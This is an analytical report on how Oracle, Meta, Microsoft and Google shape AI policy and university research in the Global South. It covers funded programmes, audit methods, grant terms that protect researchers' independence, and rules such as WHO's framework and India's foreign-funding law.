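The interviews also need careful reading because most of the 29 interviewees spoke anonymously, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. However, some of the evidence comes from documents, and one witness gave his name. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst who worked on Covid vaccine delivery in Africa, said that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about cybersecurity and unreliable electricity. Two employees recalled that sections on risks disappeared from their draft reports. According to Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, people higher up in the institute had them removed.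 Nobody alleges that Oracle saw those drafts. Managers can remove risks without the funder having to ask, so an official should request the log of internal comments as well as the log of the funder's comments.

The documented episodes support different conclusions:

| Country | What happened | Main evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | In 2020 the institute worked on a draft AI policy that called for self-driving cars | The draft | Contribution by the institute, before the Ellison money in question |
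| Kenya | Officials heard Oracle pitched so often that they spoke of "uncle Larry" | Former staff | Contribution, if the accounts are accurate |
| Rwanda | In 2021 the government sought a cheaper replacement for its Oracle systems | The public tender | A government the institute worked with tried to leave Oracle |
| Britain | The health service's ten-year plan adopted two of the institute's proposals on patient data | The institute's report and the plan | Uptake of the institute's ideas |

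The Ethiopian draft is embarrassing because it praised the country's "ideal terrain variations" for testing cars when Ethiopia was on the brink of civil war. It dates from the year before the donations counted in the investigation, so it is poor evidence of what Ellison's money did, though it shows that the institute was already keen on technology. An investigator could still compare it with the national AI policy that Ethiopia adopted in 2024. The Gates Foundation has since paid the institute to strengthen Ethiopia's AI agency, so any sentence shared by the two texts would also raise questions about later versions.

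Rwanda's tender supports the warning about lock-in, since the government complained of a "very high cost" for support and licensing. It also suggests that the institute, which had worked in Rwanda for many years, either did not try to protect Oracle's contracts or failed.

In Britain, the institute proposed a "single front door" to patient data and a host for the data outside the health service. Its health policy director also sat on a government working group that advised on the plan. This is good evidence that the government took up the institute's ideas, though the medical charity Wellcome, not Oracle, got the job of hosting the new service. In another paper, from August 2024, the institute found "good reasons" to build new health records on a system that Oracle runs, and called using a rival's platform "a controversial option". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the institute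 does not advocate for any provider, even if the advice was sound.

According to its accounts, the institute offered technology-related support to one in five of the countries where it worked in 2020, and to more than four in five in 2022. The increase coincides with Ellison's funding, but also with the pandemic, when many governments wanted help with vaccine records and online services. To separate the effects of the funding and the pandemic, a researcher could check which countries asked for the help, and whether similar advisory organisations without a technology donor made the same change.

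The published evidence shows that the institute contributed to policy in the Global South, but it does not identify a law, strategy or contract that took its content from the institute and would have been different without Ellison's funding. A government that hires the institute can still protect itself by keeping the institute's staff out of any discussion of databases or cloud services and by asking who pays each adviser's salary.

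### Meta's policy trials

Meta also works directly with governments through its Open Loop programme, which tries out rules before governments adopt them. Meta and its partners write a prototype, usually a short piece of guidance, and a small group of companies apply it to their own products for a few months. The organisers then ask the companies whether the guidance was clear, how much work it took to apply and whether it helped, and publish recommendations for policymakers.

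In Mexico, Open Loop tested guidance on making AI systems transparent and explainable. Its partners included the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory and INAI, then Mexico's privacy authority. Open Loop also ran a trial on similar topics in the Asia-Pacific region with Singapore's media development and data protection authorities. In Uruguay, it worked on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let companies analyse data while revealing less about the people in it.

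Testing draft rules with start-ups is sensible because governments often publish rules that nobody has tried to follow. A start-up can quickly find a definition that makes no sense for its product, and the regulator can learn of the problem before the rule binds anyone, at little cost to itself.

The trial's design biases its results, however. Companies volunteer, so careful firms are probably overrepresented. These companies report the burden of following the guidance, but the people whose loan applications or posts an AI system evaluates are not in the trial to report how it helped them. A rule can therefore do badly because it inconveniences companies, even though the inconvenient requirements may be the ones that would protect people. Meta also has a say in which subjects are tested. Explainability guidance is a fairly comfortable subject for a large company, more so than liability for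 harm would be.

A regulator can correct much of this by choosing the subject, including consumer groups and a few reluctant companies, and publishing the raw answers. The privacy authorities that took part in Mexico and Uruguay had particular reason to do so because they also regulated Meta.

Meta clearly contributes to the advice regulators receive through Open Loop, because it helps write both the policy prototype and the recommendations. It is harder to establish whether regulators adopt that advice. Singapore had published its model framework for AI governance before the trial, so a researcher would have to look for changes in later editions that match the recommendations. In Mexico, uptake may no longer be traceable, because the government abolished INAI in 2025 and gave its work to a ministry, which may not have kept what INAI's staff learned.

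### Microsoft's fellowship with the Stimson Center

In 2022, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI set up the Responsible AI Fellowship with the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. The fellows come from Africa, Latin America, Asia and Eastern Europe and work in universities, nonprofits, companies and government. They discuss and write about how AI affects their countries, and Microsoft says it hopes to learn from them.

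Microsoft could benefit from such advice. A lawyer in Nairobi may spot a problem with a product that nobody at the company's headquarters would think of, and if Microsoft fixes it, users benefit in every country where the product is sold. The fellowship would then have changed the company's practice without changing any government's rules.

Any influence the fellowship has on governments would come later, through its fellows. They gain contacts, publications and a line on their CVs, which may lead a ministry that needs an AI expert to call them. But Microsoft and Stimson may have chosen people the ministry would have called anyway.

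Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, spoke in India in February 2026 at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance co-founded with organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Officials from India, Kenya and the United Nations also spoke, as did a representative of the Gates Foundation. Such events and fellowships are evidence that Microsoft is present in policy discussions. A fellow's essay that reached a ministry would be a contribution to those discussions, though more the fellow's than Microsoft's.

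To investigate further, a researcher would have to list the fellows, find those who later served on a drafting committee, and compare their essays with the committee's text. A ministry can save researchers that work by asking each outside expert, before the first meeting, which companies have paid for their research, travel or fellowships in the past five years, and publishing the answers with the list of committee members.

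## Funded university research: which questions get asked

Academics who advise a ministry usually draw on research they have already done. A company that paid for some of that research may have influenced their advice by affecting which questions they studied years earlier, even without telling them what to write.

### How a grant shapes research without instructions

A call for proposals rules out some questions before anyone applies. In October 2026 the University of Cape Town won 1.6 million dollars in Google.org's Impact Challenge: AI for Science, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Its researchers will map genetic variants that affect how African patients' bodies process medicines, which could help doctors prescribe more safely. But the challenge funded only AI projects, so a pharmacologist who thought her hospital mainly needed more laboratory technicians could not have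 applied for money to hire them. More than 3,000 applicants competed for 17 grants, and many of those who got no money had presumably also spent weeks fitting a project to the call.

The funder then chooses among the applicants. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call the funding of already sympathetic scientists "industrial selection". In their example from medicine, drug companies supported researchers whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The money helped those researchers become prominent, and none of them had to be dishonest for this to happen. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

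Limits on data access can keep researchers from studying a question they are otherwise free to ask. Under a current collaboration with Meta, four university laboratories will get data about teenage users but may not request the posts those teenagers saw. They can study how much time teenagers spend on the platform, but not how particular kinds of posts affect them. Donated cloud credits also favor some questions over others, because researchers can use them to train a model but not to interview the people it affects.

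Student fellowships have slower effects. A master's student who accepts a fellowship in crop forecasting will probably stay in that field for her doctorate, and ten years later she may be supervising doctoral students herself.

Researchers' caution about getting their funding renewed is the hardest mechanism to document, because a researcher who drops an awkward question leaves no record. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes a rare visible case from the tobacco industry. Imperial Tobacco stopped its regular funding for a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped to get a pharmacy chain charged with selling tobacco to a minor. After a withdrawal like this, a faculty knows that offending a funder can end its funding, even if no one warns it.

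### From tobacco to technology

Abdalla and Abdalla take the comparison with tobacco much further. In 1986 the industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted that it had spent over 130 million dollars on independent research, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and favored research that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

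Documents from lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' motives. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents for technology companies and say they cannot prove intent, but they argue that the companies' funding distorts research regardless. They also concede that most people think technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have done more good than harm.

One well-known figure on company funding comes from the computer science departments of four leading North American universities. Of the 33 professors there who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. The rate was the same among all the AI professors in the data, at 48 of 83. The companies were funding AI researchers generally, and there is no sign in these figures that they had singled out the ethicists.

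*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In a much-quoted finding, the share with corporate ties, through an author's employer or through funding, rose from 43% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% in 2018 and 2019. The share with a corporate author rose from 24% to 71%, so the share tied to a company only by funding must have fallen from 19% to 8%. The overall rise came from companies' own researchers writing more of the influential papers, and it is weak evidence about grants to universities.

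### What recent studies have measured

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6% to a peak of 11% in 2020, then fell to 9%. Between 2018 and 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with none.

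Companies may pick better researchers. Funding also explains little of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas put the share at 13.3%, but they seem to have misread a correlation of 0.133, which must be squared to get the share explained, about 1.8%. The difference in subject matter was small too. The ten fields that company-funded papers cited most received 77% of those papers' citations and 72% of unfunded papers' citations.

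Industry authorship is more common than industry funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found an industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 language-technology papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences.

The best evidence on undisclosed ties concerns social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that were recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any. Their definition of a tie is broad, and the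 most common tie was having worked on a paper with a company's employee. But public records also miss many ties. When checked against journal editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

This study also comes closest to measuring which questions get asked. Papers with industry ties were overrepresented in research on why users share misinformation and underrepresented in research on how the platforms themselves work. This is consistent with companies preferring to have users studied. But research on mental health, where companies also have a lot to lose, showed no such imbalance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose researchers whose priorities already suited them.

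Writing meant for governments can also leave company ties undisclosed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was a vice-president at Meta.

None of these studies was designed to measure universities in the Global South. Bosten and Kleinberg report that 30% of papers at the Asia-Pacific conference had an industry author, the same share as at the North American one. But the Asia-Pacific region includes Japan and China, and authors can submit to conferences outside their region. The rate at African or Latin American universities could be higher, because they have fewer other funders, or lower, because companies concentrate their support. In the social media study, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

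### Pretoria and Wits

Google's million-dollar grants to two South African institutes are good test cases because both institutes had published some of their plans. At the University of Pretoria, IT-Online reports, the money will pay for fellowships and for research in the "priority sectors" of health care, agriculture, language technology and climate resilience. The gift is also meant to promote ethical and inclusive AI.

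Google's own African programmes also cover language and agriculture, and its earlier, smaller grants to the University of Pretoria included work on cross-lingual data and climate. Google may have been steering the university towards these subjects for years, or it may have kept funding what the university was already good at. Vukosi Marivate, who leads the Pretoria institute, also works on African speech data with money mainly from the Gates Foundation, so his interest in languages does not depend on Google. The first draft of the grant proposal would help to show who chose the four sectors. If they were already in it, the university probably did. If they were added after Google commented, an auditor should ask what they replaced.

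When the MIND Institute at Wits University opened in November 2024, it described its subject as machine, human and animal intelligence, according to the university's *Unlocking intelligence*. Google.org's grant came about ten months later, so it did not determine that subject, though the subject may be why Google.org chose the institute. Core funding also leaves an institute freer to choose its questions than a grant for a named project does. By the time of the grant, iAfrica reports, MIND had 34 fellows and more than 25 projects, in fields from reinforcement learning to digital humanities. If the digital humanities projects dwindle over the next few years, the reason would be worth investigating.

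The grant also supports policy dialogue between academia, industry and government. This dialogue deserves closer attention than the laboratory work because Google has more at stake in South African AI policy than in research on animal intelligence.

### The DeepMind curriculum

Google's advanced AI curriculum may affect more researchers than either grant. Whitehead reported that it had reached lecturers from five South African universities by November. Eusebe and Yeh (2026) write in *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa* that Google funds the curriculum because Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but makes only 1.8% of contributions to AI research. Google DeepMind wrote the courses, University College London helped with the teaching method, and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences helped adapt the examples.

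The eight courses take at least 58 hours. Students build a small language model, adapt it, make it faster and finish with a project. AIMS South Africa's *The programme* lists 62 learning objectives, of which roughly 11 concern ethics, society or the environment. These include questioning consent and ownership in datasets, designing governance that includes enforcement, and analysing what AI's use of energy, water and minerals means for African communities. None of the 62 mentions market power or dependence on foreign suppliers, two subjects that a Google curriculum might be expected to leave out.

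For the final project, students pick their own research question but must build a dialogue system, a text classifier or a summariser. A student who wants to know whether a clinic should use a chatbot at all would have to build one to answer the question. This requirement is normal in an engineering course, but it matters more if that course becomes the only advanced AI course a university offers.

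The exercises use Keras and JAX, two free software libraries that Google develops. This ties students to Google only loosely, because current versions of Keras also run on PyTorch, a rival library that Meta created. The licences also allow lecturers to rewrite the materials. However, lecturers might hesitate to replace a module if the report required by the subgrant counts only students who took the original. The university should ask which students count before it signs.

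So far, the record shows that a company wrote the syllabus and that universities are adopting it. No one can know whether graduates will ask different research questions as a result until some of them have published.

Wits also offers a course on some of what the curriculum leaves out. Wits Plus' *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence in Africa* describes six weeks of lectures on data economies, labour markets and governance, with a policy hackathon, for 17,250 rand (about 1,000 dollars). An earlier call, AI4D's *Short Course*, offered public officials and others a "fully funded" version, which the Global Center on AI Governance was to run with the university. Google may have funded it, since it had commissioned other work from the Center, but the Center also has several public funders, and confirming who paid would require the course budget.

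### The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras

In India, a Google-funded centre is much closer to policymaking. When IIT Madras opened its Centre for Responsible AI in May 2023, Google contributed $1 million and became its first "platinum consortium member", according to The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023). At the centre's first workshop, Abhishek Singh, then head of the government's Digital India Corporation, said he was sure the discussions would help India develop its framework, guidelines and policies for responsible AI.

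The computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran headed IIT Madras's center for responsible AI, to which Google contributed USD 1 million (Ranganath, 2023, *IIT Madras establishes center for responsible AI; Google contributes USD 1 million*). He later chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025. The guidelines advise the government to rely mainly on existing laws for now instead of passing a separate AI law, which suits Google and other AI companies.

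The grant is unlikely to have led to that advice, because the government had already told parliament in April 2023, a month before the centre opened, that it was not considering a law to regulate AI. Ravindran was also one of India's best-known AI researchers, so the ministry would have considered him for chairman without Google's help. Google funded his centre and he then led the drafting, but the record contains no evidence that Google took part in the drafting or that any wording came from research it had paid for.

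The ministry released an earlier draft for public comment in January 2025, so a researcher could still check some of this by comparing both versions with the centre's publications and with Google's comments, if it made any. The centre could help by publishing what a platinum member gets for its million dollars. The membership would be harmless if it bought only a logo on the website, but not if it bought a seat on the committee that sets the research agenda.

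### How to audit a funded programme

An auditor can compare the topics a research group studied before and after a grant, then do the same for a similar group that got no grant. The second comparison is necessary because research fashions change. If every laboratory in the country moved to language models in 2024, the grant is not the reason the funded group did.

Suppose an institute gets a company grant, and an auditor wants to know whether it now does less research on AI's harms and regulation. Two people who do not know the dates or the funders sort the projects by title and summary. These numbers are invented:

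| Group | Projects before | On harms or regulation | Projects after | On harms or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 40 | 12 (30%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Unfunded | 40 | 12 (30%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |

change linked to the grant = (20% − 30%) − (25% − 30%) = −5 percentage points

The share of critical research fell further in the funded group, but its number of critical projects rose by four because the grant doubled the group's work. Critics and the company could therefore each cite an accurate figure in their favor.

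Neither should be very confident, because the numbers are small. If each project is treated as an independent draw, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 80 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40) ≈ 26 percentage points

The true effect could be a large fall or a large rise. To reduce the margin of error to 10 points, the auditor would need nearly seven times as many projects, which means combining several institutes. MIND alone could not give a clear answer, because it has about 25 early projects and less than a year of history before the grant. It could still save its project list now, before the website changes.

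Following individual researchers would reveal more than counting projects. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing authors' work before and after they join a company, and the same method would work for grants. If existing staff keep their topics and only the new fellows study different ones, the grant changed the research through recruitment rather than by changing anyone's mind. If existing staff drop their critical projects, it is more likely that the funder steered their work, though an auditor should ask them why they stopped.

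The best comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed the grant, since they wanted the same money and wrote similar proposals. Google.org's science challenge had thousands of unsuccessful applicants, and Google.org could let an independent researcher use their scores.

Even a large audit of topics would miss some kinds of influence. It would put two studies of the same chatbot under the same topic, even if one left out the worst results. Checking for such omissions requires reading the papers.

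### What would be lost without the money

Marivate told The Citizen, in *Google coughs up millions to back university's AI innovation*, that the gift "significantly enhances" his institute's ability to do socially useful research and train African data scientists. He would be unlikely to criticize a donor, but fellowships do pay for students who might otherwise leave research or the country. In the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, public and nonprofit funders supported 51% of the research and companies about 10%. Nigerian researchers have far less public money available, so they would find a company's grant much harder to refuse.

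Some researchers displease the companies that fund them. Two researchers on the social media study belong to a University of Washington centre that has received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies they investigated. Okorie's work on the NOODL licence, which Meta helped to fund, is an example from the Global South. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are among the sternest critics of industry funding, but they do not want to ban it, because collaboration can give academics data they could not get elsewhere.

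The case for accepting a company's grant is strongest when it pays for work the researchers already wanted to do. A university can check this by asking each likely applicant, before the company's call for proposals opens, what she would study with the same money and no conditions. If she then proposes something else, the university has a record of the question she gave up.

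## Grant terms and institutional rules that protect independence

A university that has recorded what its researchers wanted to study can use that record when it negotiates the grant. The company's lawyers will usually write the first draft, so the university should propose its own terms. Eight terms are worth asking for, though each can fail.

### Terms to negotiate

A clause guaranteeing freedom to publish prevents a funder from suppressing results it dislikes. The clause should cover negative results and let individual researchers publish if their institution will not. It can fail if the contract defines confidential information too broadly. For example, if every performance figure for the company's model is confidential, a researcher evaluating that model cannot publish her findings.

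A grant agreement can stop the funder from editing the recipient's work by denying it the right to approve the text before publication. The agreement can still give the company 21 days to point out factual errors and genuine trade secrets, after which the recipient publishes even if the company objects. This protection fails if the comment period has no deadline, or if researchers accept every suggestion because they hope for another grant.

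Local control of data keeps the company from using records for its own purposes. Okolo told the AI Now Institute that companies may add clauses giving them access to sensitive data or usage data, and that governments without technical staff may not notice. She cited a health agreement that would give the United States access to sensitive Kenyan data for decades. The contract should let the recipient decide who uses the data, forbid the company to train models on it without separate written permission, and set a date for deletion. A company that holds the encryption keys can read the data even if it is stored inside the country.

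Portability lets the recipient move its records, instructions and test questions to another supplier. A promise of "export on request" often fails because nobody requests an export until the last month of the grant, and the files may then open only in the company's software. A trial export in the first year would reveal this problem while the company still has a reason to fix it.

Grants paid in cash instead of credits let recipients choose their suppliers, but companies have a good financial reason to resist them. In the earlier example, a million dollars in credits saved the university 250,000 dollars and cost the company 180,000, so a cash grant of equal value to the university would have cost the company 70,000 dollars more. Cash doesn't protect recipients if the agreement requires them to spend it on the company's products.

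Multi-year funding reduces grantees' fear of losing next year's money. The agreement should fix the payment dates and make payment depend on doing the work, regardless of the findings. But if the funder can cancel without cause on 30 days' notice, even a three-year grant secures only 30 days of funding at a time.

A cap on one funder's share limits the damage if that funder leaves. Suppose a research centre has 600,000 dollars from other sources and lets no funder supply more than 20% of its income:

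largest grant it can accept = 0.20 × 600,000 ÷ 0.80 = 150,000 dollars

To accept $400,000, the centre would first have to raise its other income to $1.6 million. A company can avoid the cap by giving through several bodies, so the centre should add together gifts from the company, its charitable arm and any fund in which it chooses the grantees.

The right cap on a donor's share of funding depends on who else can pay. *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* proposes that no non-member donor should supply more than 3% of the World Health Organization's (WHO) financing, or more than 1% if the donor chooses how the money is used. WHO's member governments can supply the rest, but a research centre that applied the 3% limit to all its funders would need at least 34 of them.

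The lower cap on earmarked money makes sense because earmarking can change an organisation's priorities even when the total is modest. BMJ Group reports that the Gates Foundation gave WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, more than half of it for polio and vaccine-related projects. Vaccines save many lives, but some of WHO's other priorities received little of this money.

The last term is an exit plan, which should name the budget that will pay for the service after the gift ends or explain how it will close. WHO already requires something similar for large donations of medicines. Under the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), the recipient country must agree to a phase-out plan, and the donation must not create demand that nobody can sustain afterwards. An AI exit plan will fail if a health ministry signs it without consulting the finance ministry,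 which would have to provide the money.

Few recipients will get all eight terms. Freedom to publish and control of data should come first, because a recipient cannot undo a leak or easily restore the value of a finding published too late. A small university could reasonably concede on cash if it has a good exit plan. It should also publish the agreement, as Okolo urges governments to do in Pan African Review, because a company is less likely to break a promise that journalists can read.

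### Independent evaluation as a condition of funding

A recipient could secure all eight terms and still not know whether the system works. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make finding out a requirement. Their study, published by the Eticas Foundation, draws on six sets of projects that Eticas carried out in the Global South: three audits, thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia, a group of pandemic projects for the Inter-American Development Bank, and a regional study for the United Nations.

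They also searched for work by others. In total, they counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade, or between ten and fifteen by their strictest definition. They found no full published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

The number of audits depends heavily on the definition. Chile's GobLab has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not count these as audits because GobLab published only summaries. Adding them and Eticas's own thirteen assessments would bring the total to more than twenty. The count also excludes clinical trials, such as the one in Nairobi. But researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, so most systems would still be unexamined even under a broader definition.

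Eticas has published one of its three audits. It examined Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating, using 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's high-risk predictions were correct for 68% of the men but only 39% of the women. It also missed a larger share of the younger women who deteriorated. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn staff and that the developer recalibrate the system.

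The more alarming audit covered a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk, which used 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit, and Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The commissioning institutions have never released the report, and confidentiality terms still prevent Eticas from naming the country.

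The model was meant to find children whose rights were at risk, but it predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separated them from their families, because that was the outcome it could predict best. A child the agency had never noticed could therefore get a low score. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its developers had excluded that age group from training and testing.

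The headline accuracy measure was 0.94 out of 1, but the model missed 27% of the children who were later separated. False alarms would have been far more common than correct ones. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and the system flagged the 5% with the highest scores. For every 1,000 children, that gives:

children correctly flagged = 3 × 0.73 ≈ 2.2

share of alerts that were correct = 2.2 ÷ 50 ≈ 4%

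A 4% rate might be acceptable if an alert led only to an offer of help, but a caseworker who had heard "94% accurate" would badly misjudge it. Outsiders cannot check the findings because Eticas has published only its own anonymised summary. A third audit, of a system that matched job seekers to vacancies, has also not been released.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder of AI in the Global South that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They propose five conditions for grants, loans and contracts:

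1. Require independent evaluation from design through deployment, in proportion to the system's power over people, and pay for it from the project's budget.
2. Evaluate what happens to people, with help from affected communities and local experts, instead of testing only the model.
3. Include AI risks in the checks that funders already make on grantees and projects.
4. Agree in the contract to publish the findings, before anyone knows what they are.
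5. Pay for open tools and tests that work with any supplier's model.

They add that people in the regions where the systems run should do the evaluating.

The authors have a stake in this advice. Eticas's commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, as the paper discloses. The paper also calls such work cheap without giving a price. Funders can limit this conflict of interest by paying several evaluators, including local universities, and letting none of them set the rules for who qualifies.

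Experience elsewhere suggests that conditions work best when payment depends on meeting them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that compliance with rules on public access to research passed 80% once funders tied grant payments to it. By contrast, fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's law on auditing hiring algorithms published an audit. A funder could hold back the last 10% of a grant until the evaluation is public.

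No major funder is widely known to have adopted all five conditions since the paper appeared in mid-2026. The Gates Foundation's language commitment of September 2026 comes close to meeting the fifth, because it calls for open data and shared benchmarks. Earlier, the Inter-American Development Bank made an ethics screening that Eticas designed in 2020 a standing part of its internal checks. This was only a partial success, because screening happens before a system reaches the public.

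### What existing institutions forbid

Institutions can also set rules in advance, which spares individual researchers from having to argue with a donor. These five differ widely in what they try to prevent:

| Rule | What it forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| WHO framework | Company money for setting norms, and staff on loan from companies | WHO's secretariat, overseen by member states |
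| UN guidelines on business partners | Partnerships with companies involved in serious abuses, banned weapons or tobacco | Each UN agency, for its own partnerships |
| University gift policies | Usually, donor control over appointments and research | Senior managers or a gift committee |
| Sponsorship rules at FAccT, an AI ethics conference | Sponsors' control over the programme | The conference's organisers |
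| India's foreign-contribution law | Foreign donations without a government certificate or permission | The home ministry |

WHO's rules, which it still applies in 2026, are the best model for a regulator. They bar companies from paying for norm-setting, which the World Health Assembly defined broadly to include gathering information and preparing a text as well as deciding on it. Companies may still submit evidence. A ministry that copied the rule could read Google's comments on its AI strategy but could not let Google pay for the drafting.

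The rules are harder to apply than they look. WHO (2019) admitted it had struggled to define how much outsiders may contribute to its norms. A specialist unit gives advice, but the unit that would work with the donor usually makes the final decision. *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO’s Consultative Processes* found too little transparency in WHO's consultations on alcohol policy, even though WHO had promised in the framework to publish information about outside participants.

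Donors can also bypass an institution's rules by giving through a separate foundation. The WHO Foundation, set up in 2020, raises money from sources that WHO may not approach directly. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) found that 62% of the $82.8 million the foundation had disclosed by the end of 2023 came from anonymous donors. Social media companies were among the largest groups of named donors. In *Setting the Record Straight*, the foundation replies that it knows and vets every donor and withholds names only from the public. This vetting may keep out the worst donors, but outsiders cannot check it. A university's gift policy should therefore also cover any separate foundation that raises money for the university.

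The UN guidelines mainly screen out companies with a bad record, so they can miss a conflict of interest with a respectable one. In 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) agreed to a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that works for intelligence and immigration agencies. When privacy groups objected, the WFP replied that Palantir would not have access to data that could identify aid recipients, and kept the partnership. The WFP enforces the guidelines itself, so its critics had no independent body to appeal to.

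University policies often fail because managers make exceptions in private. After Jeffrey Epstein's conviction for a sex offence, senior administrators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let him keep donating as long as the gifts were small and unpublicised. The university then had no written policy on controversial donors. A written policy would have helped only if it required someone outside the fundraising office to approve exceptions.

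A recipient can turn away a large sponsor. In 2021 the research conference FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship after the company forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two leaders of its AI ethics team. A conference with several other sponsors can do this more easily than a laboratory that depends on one sponsor for its salaries.

### Laws on foreign money

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act is much stronger than any of these policies, and much more dangerous to critics of the government. An organisation must usually hold a certificate to receive foreign donations and renew it every five years. The government can cancel the certificate if the organisation breaks the rules or "in public interest". *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (Sriram, 2026) reports 14,449 active certificates and 22,498 cancelled ones. Many cancellations may have followed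 ordinary failures to file accounts, so the total alone does not show political motives.

In January 2024, for example, the home ministry cancelled the certificate of the Centre for Policy Research, a leading Delhi think tank that had sometimes criticised government policy. The ministry objected to the centre's publications on current affairs, a subject that is hard for a policy think tank to avoid.

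Under the 2026 Bill, if an organisation failed to renew its certificate, a government authority would take over everything it had built wholly or partly with foreign money. Sriram gives the example of a hospital built with foreign donations that now runs on Indian money. It would have to keep renewing its certificate or lose the building. New rules also require an organisation to have spent at least a million rupees (a little over 10,000 dollars) of foreign money in the past two years to show that it is active. The hospital might therefore have to seek foreign donations just to keep what it owns. The Bill provides no hearing or appeal when the government refuses renewal.

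The government says India's FCRA Bill 2026 would prevent misuse while still allowing foreign money for health, education and research (Mehta, *FCRA Bill 2026 seeks balance between security and foreign funding*, 2026). Amnesty International said the Bill would worsen a "punitive and restrictive environment" (JURIST, *India faces criticism over proposed expansion of foreign funding rights on NGOs*, 2026). Critics increasingly see the existing law as a political weapon (Deccan Herald, 2026). Parliament sent the Bill to a 31-member committee in August (The New Indian Express, *FCRA Bill referred to JPC amid din in both Houses*, 2026). In early December, the law minister said the lower house would debate it once the committee had finished (Outlook India, *FCRA Bill May Return To Parliament*).

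India's foreign-funding law is also poorly suited to limiting company influence, because it restricts grants based on where the money comes from instead of whether the giver has an interest in the recipient's work. Since 2016 it has exempted many Indian subsidiaries of foreign companies, so Google's Indian subsidiary may be able to fund an AI policy centre more easily than a foreign human rights charity can.

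A government that wants to limit company influence could write a narrower law that requires public bodies and their advisers to disclose gifts from companies affected by their decisions, and bans such gifts to regulators. Foreign and domestic companies should face the same rules, and a court should hear appeals before anyone loses money or property.

### Pooled and public funds

A pooled fund can give a laboratory some independence from a company that contributes to it, as long as the company does not choose the grantees. The largest test of this approach is Current AI, which makes grants for public-interest AI. It launched in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune (2025). Current AI (2025) names seven core partners: Google, the software company Salesforce, the French government and four philanthropic bodies.

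With that mix, Google cannot claim the fund as its own. But the people who run a pooled fund can also have several roles. According to geopolitique.eu's *CEO, AI Collaborative*, Martin Tisné founded Current AI and chairs its board. He also runs AI Collaborative, one of the core partners, and was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit where the fund began. He knows the field well and his philanthropy does not sell AI, but he should still leave the room if the board considers a grant to an organisation that AI Collaborative already supports.

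Applicants should ask Current AI who reads their proposals and who votes on them, because a company that sees every application learns what local researchers and start-ups plan to build, even if it has no vote. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* lists auditing among the partnership's aims, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no rule requiring independent evaluation of the deployed systems it funds.

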